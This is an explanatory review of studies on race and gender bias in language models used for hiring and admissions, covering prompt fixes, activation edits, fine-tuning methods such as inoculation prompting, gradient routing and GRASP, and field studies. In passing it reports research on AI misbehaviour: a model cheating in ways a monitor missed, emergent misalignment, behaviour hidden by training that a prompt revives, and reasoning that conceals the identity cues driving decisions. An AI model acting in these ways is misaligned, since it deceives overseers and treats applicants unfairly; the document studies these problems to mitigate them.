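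The bias score is the standard deviation of the decisions on one profile under all four races (with yes as 1 and no as 0), averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 to this average if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's hiring score of 8.55 therefore means that race changed the decision for 17% to 20% of profiles.

Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants in both tasks and admitted 26% more White than Black applicants to university. LLaMA hired 60% more Asian than White applicants.

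Six fairness prompts failed to fix this. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its hiring bias score from 8.55 to 20.34, and adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical had a similar effect. The other four prompts, three of which stressed the importance of fairness, made Gemma reject every applicant. LLaMA accepted nearly every applicant under all six prompts. Rejecting everyone and accepting everyone both produce a perfect bias score of zero, so the score can't be interpreted without the acceptance rate.

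To edit the models, Nguyen and Tan looked for a race subspace, a set of directions that together encode race. They used a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Take two profiles with different names, a source and a target.
2. Replace the part of the target's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of the source's activation.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer it would have given if the target had carried the source's name.
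4. Adjust the subspace to make this happen as often as possible.

The best subspaces for Gemma had 500 dimensions, about a quarter of the activation, and lay in a middle layer at the last token of the prompt. In 84% to 85% of tests, swapping them had the same effect as changing the name. The researchers then either replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races, or deleted them. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size.

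| Edit to Gemma | Admissions bias score | Change in acceptance rate (points) | Hiring bias score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | – | 8.55 | – |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | +5.0 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | +7.6 | 0 | −64.4 |
| Delete a random subspace | 0 | −55.4 | 0 | −64.4 |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57% in admissions and 37% in hiring. Deletion did better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. The random deletion did the same, so this failure probably has little to do with race. As in the two-number example, deletion can push activations far from the values that later layers normally receive.

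After averaging, the hiring score was 5.31, which means that race still changed the decision for 11% to 12% of profiles. The overall acceptance rates don't show this because they were almost equal, at 66% to 67.5% for all four groups.

Averaging was less successful with LLaMA. It cut the admissions score by about a third, but White applicants then did better than Asian applicants, the reverse of the original order. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84, as the acceptance rate fell from 83% to 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to 85% for White applicants.

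The researchers also tested whether Gemma's admissions subspace worked in other settings. In hiring, averaging it reduced the bias score by 63%. But when the same admissions details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging reduced the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. A subspace learned from bulleted lists did work on paragraphs, which the researchers could not explain. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging the race subspace reduced bias no more than averaging the entire activation did. None of LLaMA's subspaces transferred usefully.

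### Anti-bias prompts in realistic settings

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested larger models on real résumés, most of them from a set of 111 in information technology. They varied the names and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias statements, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a long passage on fairness. The gaps below are averages over the four statements unless otherwise noted.

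With a short prompt, the statements seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates was 2 percentage points or less in all seven models tested, although GPT-4o favoured women by nearly 4 points. When the researchers added that the job was at Meta, along with Meta's locations and text about company culture from its careers page, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose to between 6.6 and 8.9 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. It reached nearly 12 points for Mistral Small 24B, and almost 15 with one of the four statements. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

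The researchers suspected that the careers page had caused the gaps by praising diversity. But the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted those passages. The gaps also appeared in a version about a job at Palantir in Texas.

A change in overall interview rates may partly explain this result. With the short prompt, Mistral recommended 87% of candidates, which left few borderline candidates for whom a name could change the decision. With the Meta text, it recommended 40%. Testing a model in a setting where it approves nearly everyone can therefore make the model look fairer than it would be in a selective process.

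Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer shrank the gaps, though GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by about 4 points. The gaps grew again when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Under one statement, GPT-4o then recommended interviews for 12.6% of Black candidates, twice the 6.3% rate for White candidates.

Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning mode, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. There was no mention in its reasoning that identity had affected the decision. In one pair, the model recommended a Black woman with a military background on the stated grounds that her skills were transferable, but rejected a White man with the same résumé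 partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same pattern with religion in loan decisions.

### Editing race and gender at every layer

Karvonen and Marks then applied the midpoint edit to the four models whose internal values they could access. They used short invented scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues (2023) to find one direction for race and one for gender at each layer, then applied the edit at every token in every layer. In early trials, deleting the directions had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

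They also divided each number in the difference between groups by its standard deviation before setting the direction, because this did less damage to the Gemma 3 models. The edit therefore does not meet LEACE's condition, so the case for it depends on how the models behaved. If the standard deviations in the two-number example were 1 and 2, the new direction would be proportional to (3, 2), and editing along it would leave an average difference of about (−0.9, 1.4) between men and women.

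The table shows the racial gap in the Meta setting. Positive numbers indicate a gap in favour of Black candidates, and negative numbers a gap in favour of White candidates. In the college version, the researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

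| Model | Gap with names, before → after | Gap with colleges, before → after | Loss on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 0.1 |

After editing, every average gap was below 2.5 points, including in a test that combined General Motors' company text with strict selection. The gaps for single prompts varied more, and with one statement Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points. Each of these figures comes from about 220 pairs of decisions, so changing one decision moves the gap by almost half a point.

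The college result matters most for the argument about proxies because the researchers had found the race direction using scenarios unrelated to these colleges, and editing it still removed most of the gap. This suggests that the models were mostly responding to race inferred from the college, rather than to the college's prestige or location, and that they represented it much as they represented race inferred from a name. If so, an edit can counteract proxies that nobody listed, as long as they affect the decision through that representation. The edit could miss a bias in a model that had learned to value a college directly, because that model would not need to represent race at all.

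Nguyen and Tan ran a control in which they edited a random direction, but Karvonen and Marks do not report one. Such a control would help, because their edit changed more than the gap between Black and White candidates. In the Meta setting, Gemma 3 12B recommended 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and about 67% of each after it. With Mistral, both groups ended up close to the earlier rate for White candidates, as one would expect if the edit removed only an advantage for Black candidates.

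The researchers also did not measure whether the edited models chose better candidates. The résumés had no independent rating of quality, and MMLU does not test whether a model can tell a strong applicant from a weak one. A model could have a small racial gap even if editing had made it worse at judging résumés.

The edit covered only two races and two genders. A midpoint between two groups is easy to define, but covering more groups would require several directions and a choice of neutral point among them. The edit also requires access to a model's internal values. The researchers could measure bias in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini but not edit them, so an employer that uses such a model would have to ask its developer to make the edit.

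### Why one edit transferred better

Nguyen and Tan's edit could fail when the same information appeared in a different layout, while Karvonen and Marks's carried over from invented scenarios to real résumés. The two designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Models edited | 2 to 3 billion weights | 12 to 27 billion weights |
| How they located race | Training a subspace to reproduce the effect of a name on decisions | Subtracting group averages |
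| Source of the data | A single task and prompt format | Short scenarios separate from the résumés |
| Size of the edit | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
| Where it applied | One layer, last token | Every layer and token |
| Measure of bias | Decisions that differ on the same profile | Net gap between groups |

How Nguyen and Tan located race probably matters. They trained their subspace to change the model's answers, at the token just before the answer. A large subspace trained this way could also capture information about the decision and the layout of the prompt. Replacing it in another format would then disrupt much more than race, which is consistent with the collapse in acceptance rates. A difference between group averages is less likely to capture such details, because everything the two groups' texts share cancels out.

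Editing every layer also leaves a model fewer chances to infer race again from the name. With a single edit at the last token, later layers can still use information from the unedited earlier tokens. The larger models may also represent race more consistently. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Some of the contrast comes from the measures, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net gap. Averaging Gemma's hiring subspace turned a net advantage of 7.5 points for White over Black applicants into a 1.5-point disadvantage, which would have met Karvonen and Marks's 2.5-point mark. The bias score, which counts every affected profile, fell by only 37%.

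### Tests of prompts and internal values in 2026

Later work supports the finding that prompts are unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's decisions with those it made when it received no information about race or gender. Telling the model not to discriminate only partly reduced the bias, and made its answers less like those it gave without that information. The same comparison could be used to test an edited model. If an edit removes only race, the model should treat a named candidate as it treats the same résumé without a name.

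Some of the bias may come from post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that post-training made models far more sensitive to demographic identity. It shifted their internal representation of disability towards lower chances of being hired, and their representations of race and gender towards higher chances. An edit limited to race and gender could therefore leave a disadvantage for disabled applicants in place.

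Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, reused Karvonen and Marks's hiring task but did not repeat the edit. They tested three smaller models with a plain prompt and found no significant difference in hiring rates by race or gender, which is consistent with the small gaps that Karvonen and Marks found before adding company details. Fuentes and Mueller also found a direction for expertise, and pushing activations along it changed how many candidates the models hired. They report in the main text that internal signals affecting hiring differed between demographic groups, but their detailed results show no significant differences in expertise scores, so the study is weak evidence of hidden bias in hiring.

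*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can produce equal outcomes across racial groups while still differing internally in how it processes them. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a Black or White name. The model approved 27.1% of the Black-named applications and 27.3% of the White-named ones. Yet the average difference between its activations for the two sets grew through the layers, then nearly disappeared at the final layer.

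To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations. In some middle layers, a push towards the Black average turned nearly all of 32 approved White-named applications into denials. Pushing approved Black-named applications towards the White average changed few decisions. In Qwen2.5 14B, a Chinese model, Black-named applications were more sensitive. Differences between names from the same racial group were much smaller and had weaker effects, so a change of name alone does not explain the result.

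These edits were very large, however. The average racial difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, and the researchers multiplied it by up to 40. The experiment shows that the model can use this information to make a decision, but not that it does so with ordinary applications.

Tripathy and Buckmann also looked for features that represent race using sparse autoencoders, which SHIFT relies on. They found none that clearly did, perhaps because the model spreads the information over many features or because their autoencoders were too small. SHIFT would therefore have had no obvious feature to remove from this model.

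## Experiments that steer what a model learns in fine-tuning

An employer that fine-tunes a language model on its own hiring records can try to influence which cues the model learns, rather than edit the model afterwards. Several methods for this appeared between 2024 and 2026, and their developers tested them on tasks such as scoring restaurant reviews and writing code.

### Measuring which cue a model uses

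Researchers can find out which of two cues a model tends to pick up by giving it examples where both cues predict the label equally well, then testing it on cases where they predict different labels. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They used in-context learning, putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

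In one test, the examples labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. When GPT-3 then labelled favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews, it followed sentiment 92.4% of the time. An instruction to classify by topic cut this to 1.1%, and replacing the labels 1 and 0 with "movie" and "food" cut it to 0.5%.

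Other tendencies were harder to change. The version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions kept using sentiment instead of the final punctuation mark, even when researchers told it to use punctuation or added examples whose labels only punctuation could explain.

In another set of tests, the label matched both whether an online comment was toxic and which gender, race or religion it mentioned. The models showed no clear preference for either cue. They may still have used gender, because a model that followed gender in half of the conflicting cases would score about 50%, the same as one that guessed.

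*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test in which the weights did change. In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs receive a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In one task, the continuation had to be positive if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative otherwise. The word "review" appeared next to the high ratings in training, so the model could use that word instead of the rating.

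They estimated how easily the model could extract each cue by counting the bits needed to describe where the cue occurred, given the model's internal values. The easier the intended cue was to extract relative to the spurious one, the better the model did when the two disagreed. Counterexamples helped, but harder cues required more of them. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, the spurious cue had to appear without the intended one in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts before the model handled such cases well. This fits what Hermann and colleagues found about available cues in image models.

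These models are long out of date, but later work uses the same basic design. Some AI safety researchers now study "generalization propensities", meaning which of several behaviours a model learns by default when all of them do about equally well in training. They prefer this term because "inductive bias" often refers to lower-level properties than, for example, a tendency to deceive. They want to learn how to change these propensities, and their list of possible interventions includes:

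- filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training;
- conditional pretraining, which adds descriptive labels to that data;
- character training, which trains a model towards chosen traits;
- inoculation prompting;
- gradient routing.

An employer normally has no control over pretraining, so the methods that work in fine-tuning are the most relevant to hiring.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

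Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents a model from using a chosen concept while it learns a task. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe how it works:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of change, either with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, or with a sparse autoencoder.
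3. Have a person or another language model read the texts that most strongly activate each direction, and pick the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it again, removing those directions from its activations throughout training.
5. Stop removing them once training is over.

The fourth step is the same deletion that experimenters use to edit finished models, applied during training instead.

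Deleting a concept during fine-tuning can keep a model from learning to use it, even though the finished model gets the concept back. Suppose a simple model scores applicants by *w·h*, where *h* is the activation and *w* is a list of weights. Each training example changes *w* by a multiple of *h*. If the second number in *h* represents gender and the deletion sets it to zero, training never changes the second weight. The gender information returns after training, but the model has not learned to use it. The protection is less complete in a real network, where the same information can affect the score in other ways.

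Riché and colleagues compared concept ablation with several other methods in nine experiments. Each training set combined a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it should not, such as giving reckless advice. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than inoculation prompting did. However, they found the unwanted directions differently from the original method, so the comparison doesn't settle how well the original would have done.

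### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The method does not require access to the model's activations.

Two groups published the method under the same title in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the fine-tuned model answered in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

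The likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the training answers more probable. If the prompt asks for Spanish, a Spanish answer is already probable, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

The method also works against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues found that adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the problem for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

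The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested a spurious cue. They trained Llama 3 8B to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious cue. Instructions that named an irrelevant cue, such as shoe size, did much worse, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

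Wichers and colleagues also found that an instruction worked better if it made the original model rely more on ambiance before any training, with a correlation of 0.90. They offer a rough formula for this. Let *T₀* be how strongly the original model shows a trait with an ordinary prompt, *Tₛ* how strongly it does so with the inoculation instruction, and *T\** the level in the training data. After training, the level with an ordinary prompt is about

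T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ),

where *k* is the share of the change that carries over from one prompt to the other. Suppose that *T₀* is 10 on a scale of 0 to 100, *T\** is 90 and *k* is 1. Without an inoculation instruction, *Tₛ* is also 10 and the model ends up at 90. An instruction that raises the trait to 70 leaves the finished model at 30, whereas one that raises it only to 20 leaves the model at 80.

The formula applies to wanted traits too. In one test, the training answers were both empathetic and playful, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only empathy. Asking for playful answers also made the answers more empathetic, so the model learned little of either. An employer with biased records could add "Prefer male candidates" to the training prompts. But if this instruction also made the model value leadership experience more, fine-tuning would teach it less to value that experience, even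 if it mattered for the job.

The instruction may also fail to produce the behaviour. In one of Riché and colleagues' experiments, inoculation had little benefit for a model that refused to write hate speech on request. A model trained not to discriminate might similarly ignore an instruction to prefer men.

Their alternative is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They attach this adapter and keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. Adapters worked in all three experiments where prompts could not reliably produce the trait. They also gave the best trade-offs on average across the nine experiments, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. An employer could train the first adapter on generated decisions that favour men over equally qualified women.

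Another risk is that inoculation hides a behaviour instead of preventing it. Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation instruction could bring the unwanted behaviour back, even prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". If hiring models behaved the same way, a recruiter could revive a preference for men by telling the model not to favour them. The basic version of the adapter method added no such triggers in the three experiments that tested for them.

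### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which parts of a network each training example can change. During training, it multiplies the gradients by a mask, usually of ones, which let an update through, and zeros, which block it. The network still computes its output as usual.

To remove an unwanted ability, they use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

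1. Add new units to some of the network's layers.
2. Train on all the data, but direct the updates from unwanted examples mainly to the new units.
3. Delete the new units, then train briefly on wanted examples to repair any damage.

One experiment tested gradient routing on a small language model trained on children's stories, and treated stories that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the model's ability to handle them better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data did.

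Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which the part of the network that learns from the labelled examples also learns related material. In another experiment, they routed the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the activations. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number without being routed there. Absorption would help with proxies if routing the word "women's" also captured subtler signs of gender, but it could do harm if it captured a relevant skill that more women than men have.

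In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Their model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, only one of which an automatic monitor could detect. When they penalised detected cheating, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts. When they instead routed the updates from detected cheating to an adapter and then removed the adapter, almost all cheating disappeared.

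The penalty's failure resembles a result from De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose classifier gave more weight to other signs of gender after they deleted pronouns from biographies. Gradient routing requires someone or something to flag at least some of the unwanted examples. This would be harder with hiring records than with cheating solutions, which a monitor can recognise, because a biased rejection may look just like a fair one.

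### How GRASP finds a spurious direction

The methods so far need someone to name or recognise the unwanted behaviour. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRASP ("gradient projection of associated spurious patterns"), which looks for it without labels.

These experiments start from a causal account of how a spurious cue gets into the data. The people who build a fine-tuning dataset choose its task, but their choices also give the examples other shared features. For example, the creators of the insecure-code dataset asked a model to write code with hidden flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example combined a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone who means harm). The creators' intentions were a common cause of both, and the data gave no way to separate them.

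A persona can affect answers on any subject, which would explain why emergent misalignment spreads so widely. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it, found that it did not appear when the training data gave an educational reason for the same kind of insecure code. Hiring records could have a similar structure, because both the skills rewarded and the groups favoured depend on a firm's recruiters.

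GRASP works with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that leaves each original weight matrix *W* alone and learns a correction *ΔW* to add to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that each example's gradient is the sum of a task part and a spurious part, and that three conditions hold:

- **Coherence.** The spurious part pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only its strength varies. In the simplest case this direction is *u*ₛ*v*ₛᵀ, where *v*ₛ is a pattern in the layer's input and *u*ₛ is the change it causes in the layer's output.
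- **Complexity.** The task part is spread over many directions. Writing insecure code, for instance, involves many different kinds of flaw.
- **Surprise.** The spurious part is much stronger than the average task part, because the original model did not expect the persona to accompany the task.

Under these conditions, the strongest single pattern in *ΔW* should be the spurious one. GRASP therefore begins with an ordinary fine-tune and applies singular value decomposition, which writes *ΔW* as a sum of patterns in order of strength:

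ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

It keeps *u₁* and *v₁*, called *u* and *v* from here on, for each matrix. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that

|u·uₛ| × |v·vₛ| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − error,

where *a* is the average strength of the spurious part, *m* is the size of the average task part, *r* is the number of directions over which the task is spread, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 on the left would be a perfect match. With *r* = 16 and a negligible error, the guaranteed match is at least 0.9 if the spurious part is five times as strong as the task part, and 0.5 if they are equally strong. If the spurious part is half as strong, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

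GRASP then discards the first fine-tune and starts again from the original model. At each step, it replaces the gradient *g* for each matrix with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The term ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along the spurious pattern, and the subtraction removes that part. For example, if *u* and *v* are both (1, 0), the rule sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged.

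Standard optimisers rescale gradients before applying them, so some of the pattern can leak back in. The leak was small in one experiment, where the pattern's average share of the learned correction was 0.015 with GRASP, compared with 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Insecure code, medical advice and political lean

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion weights on the insecure-code dataset. They measured misalignment by asking it eight general questions 100 times each. They also measured how often it wrote insecure code, which counts as success here because that was the task it was trained on. The table gives percentages. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

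| Method | Misaligned, excluding incoherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
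| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP's advantage over the better version of concept ablation is clearer in the last column than in the first. Even if all 800 answers were independent, the true rate of misaligned answers could be as high as about 0.4% when none were found. The concept ablation figures also come from Casademunt and colleagues' work, not from a new run under the same conditions.

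Blocking gender may stop working as fine-tuning continues, as happened with the labelled direction. That direction came from comparing activations for aligned and misaligned answers, and blocking it worked for one epoch. After a second, much of the misalignment had returned. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona along new directions.

In the second experiment, a model with 1.5 billion weights learned from 7,049 conversations that contained subtly bad medical advice. It was meant to keep giving such advice on medical questions without becoming misaligned elsewhere. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5. A version of concept ablation that used GRASP's direction left 1.3% of answers misaligned but scored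 2.85 for style, so neither method was better on both measures. Removing the direction only when the model ran cut misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions.

The third experiment is the closest to hiring because people wrote the training text in everyday life. The researchers selected 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and fine-tuned the same small model on them. They scored the model's writing on unrelated political topics from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and the substance of its financial advice from 0 to 5.

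| Model | Political lean | Financial substance |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Concept ablation with GRASP's direction | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Direction removed only in use | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the political shift by 55% and gave better advice than the other fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning had made the advice worse, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the lost quality. The model without fine-tuning did best on both measures.

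Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose all three datasets because their assumptions plausibly held there. The experiments therefore show that GRASP can work under favourable conditions, but not how often real datasets meet those conditions.

### Removing a concept or only new reliance on it

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to removing a concept from a model's activations, because the original model may use it in legitimate ways. A model that reads job applications might need the concept of gender to work out whom "she" refers to in a letter of recommendation. They argue that fine-tuning should leave the concept in place and only avoid making the model rely on it in new ways.

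GRASP therefore does nothing about a prejudice the model already had. Its rule holds *uᵀWv*, which measures how strongly a layer turns the input pattern *v* into the output change *u*, roughly constant. Suppose *v* represents signs that an applicant is a man, *u* is a push towards recommending an interview, and the original model has a value of 2. If training on biased records would raise the value to 5, GRASP keeps it near 2, so the model learns no new prejudice but keeps the old one. If an employer's records were fair and ordinary fine-tuning would have lowered the value to zero, GRASP would also prevent that improvement, provided it had picked out this direction.

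Concept ablation fine-tuning has a similar limit, because it stops removing the concept when training ends. While the concept is absent, no training signal corrects the weights that respond to it, so any bias the model already had can return afterward. To prevent this, a developer could keep removing the concept while the model is in use, as Karvonen and Marks did, or train on fair decisions with the concept left in place so that training can correct the bias. This matters for hiring because general-purpose models often treat applicants differently by race or gender before any employer has fine-tuned them.

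The surprise condition also means that GRASP will probably miss a bias the original model already shares and pick out some other pattern. Fine-tuning pushes up the score of each word the model is trained to predict, in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that word. The push is nine times as strong for a biased decision that the original model gave a probability of 0.1 as for one it gave a probability of 0.9. A bias the model already shares therefore adds little to *ΔW*.

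Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the method ignores associations that already fit the original model's predictions. In hiring, though, a common stereotype can fit those predictions and still be unlawful to act on. How much this matters depends on the model, since many recent models slightly favour women, and records that favour men might differ enough from their predictions for GRASP to detect the bias.

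A surprising pattern can also be legitimate. If a firm in Wales required all its staff to speak Welsh, a model trained on its records might learn a strong and unexpected preference for Welsh speakers, which GRASP could then block. GRASP can save people the work of searching for a cue, but they still have to decide whether it is unwanted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the patterns and using knowledge of the field to judge which to remove.

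### Prospects for a test on hiring

None of these experiments used job applications, and there appears to be no published test of inoculation prompting on résumé screening. Research on language models in hiring has mostly measured bias in finished models, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* does. The case for using these fine-tuning methods in hiring therefore depends on results from other tasks.

Hiring data could be harder to work with. In most of the experiments, the unwanted trait was present in every training example or sharply separated some examples from others. Recruiters who hire 60% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women leave a much weaker pattern. Many screening models also give one-word answers, so fine-tuning may change them in only a few directions. The strongest direction might reflect the share of applicants the firm accepts, in which case GRASP would block part of the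 task instead of the bias.

Researchers could adapt Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment by using each method to fine-tune a language model on the scores with the added male advantage. They would need to vary the size of the advantage, because GRASP might miss a small one. They would also need to test the fine-tuned models with instructions not to discriminate. Recruiters are likely to use such instructions, and these could bring back a preference that inoculation had only hidden.

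## Hiring systems in use, in field studies, audits and courts

A screening model affects who gets a job only through people's decisions. Recruiters may ignore its recommendations, interviewers make their own judgements, and some applicants turn down offers. A change in the model's recommendations may therefore lead to a smaller change in who is hired, or none.

### Rewarding uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the written application alone, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed.

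The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then let each choose whom to interview from nearly 40,000 later ones. The ordinary model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picked the highest. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + α × uncertainty of the estimate.

The 2024 version of *Hiring as Exploration* sets *α* at 1.96, so the score is roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose one applicant has a familiar background and an estimated chance of 12%, with a standard error of 1 point. Another has an unusual background and an estimated chance of 9%, with a standard error of 4 points. Their scores are 14.0 and 16.8, so the exploring model would interview the second applicant first. As it interviews more people with that background, the uncertainty shrinks, which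 reduces the bonus.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The ordinary model chose people with a better chance of being hired than the recruiters did, but it more than halved the Black and Hispanic share. The exploring model more than doubled that share and kept most of the gain in the hiring rate. Both models selected a larger share of women than the recruiters did.

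These models' inputs included race, ethnicity and gender. When Li and colleagues withheld that information from the exploring model, it still selected larger shares of Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. The main difference from the version with that information was that it chose more Asian and fewer White applicants. Exploration therefore did not require anyone to name the groups to favour, unlike the bonus for variety that Wu and colleagues gave to language models.

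Neither model decided whom the company interviewed. The shares in the second column are exact, because the researchers knew every applicant's race, but the models' hiring rates are estimates, because nobody knows how the applicants whom recruiters rejected would have done at interview. To estimate this, the researchers gave extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the rejected ones. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of a certain type, each of those interviewed would count as twenty.

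This works only if recruiters did not use information missing from the records. That is plausible here, since they never met the applicants and saw largely the same information as the researchers. The estimate is weakest for the types of applicants recruiters almost never interviewed, who are also the ones an exploring model is most likely to choose.

A second check was possible because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were more lenient than others. Some applicants got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their application. Among these borderline applicants, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This is good evidence that following the model on borderline cases would have changed who was hired as well as who was interviewed.

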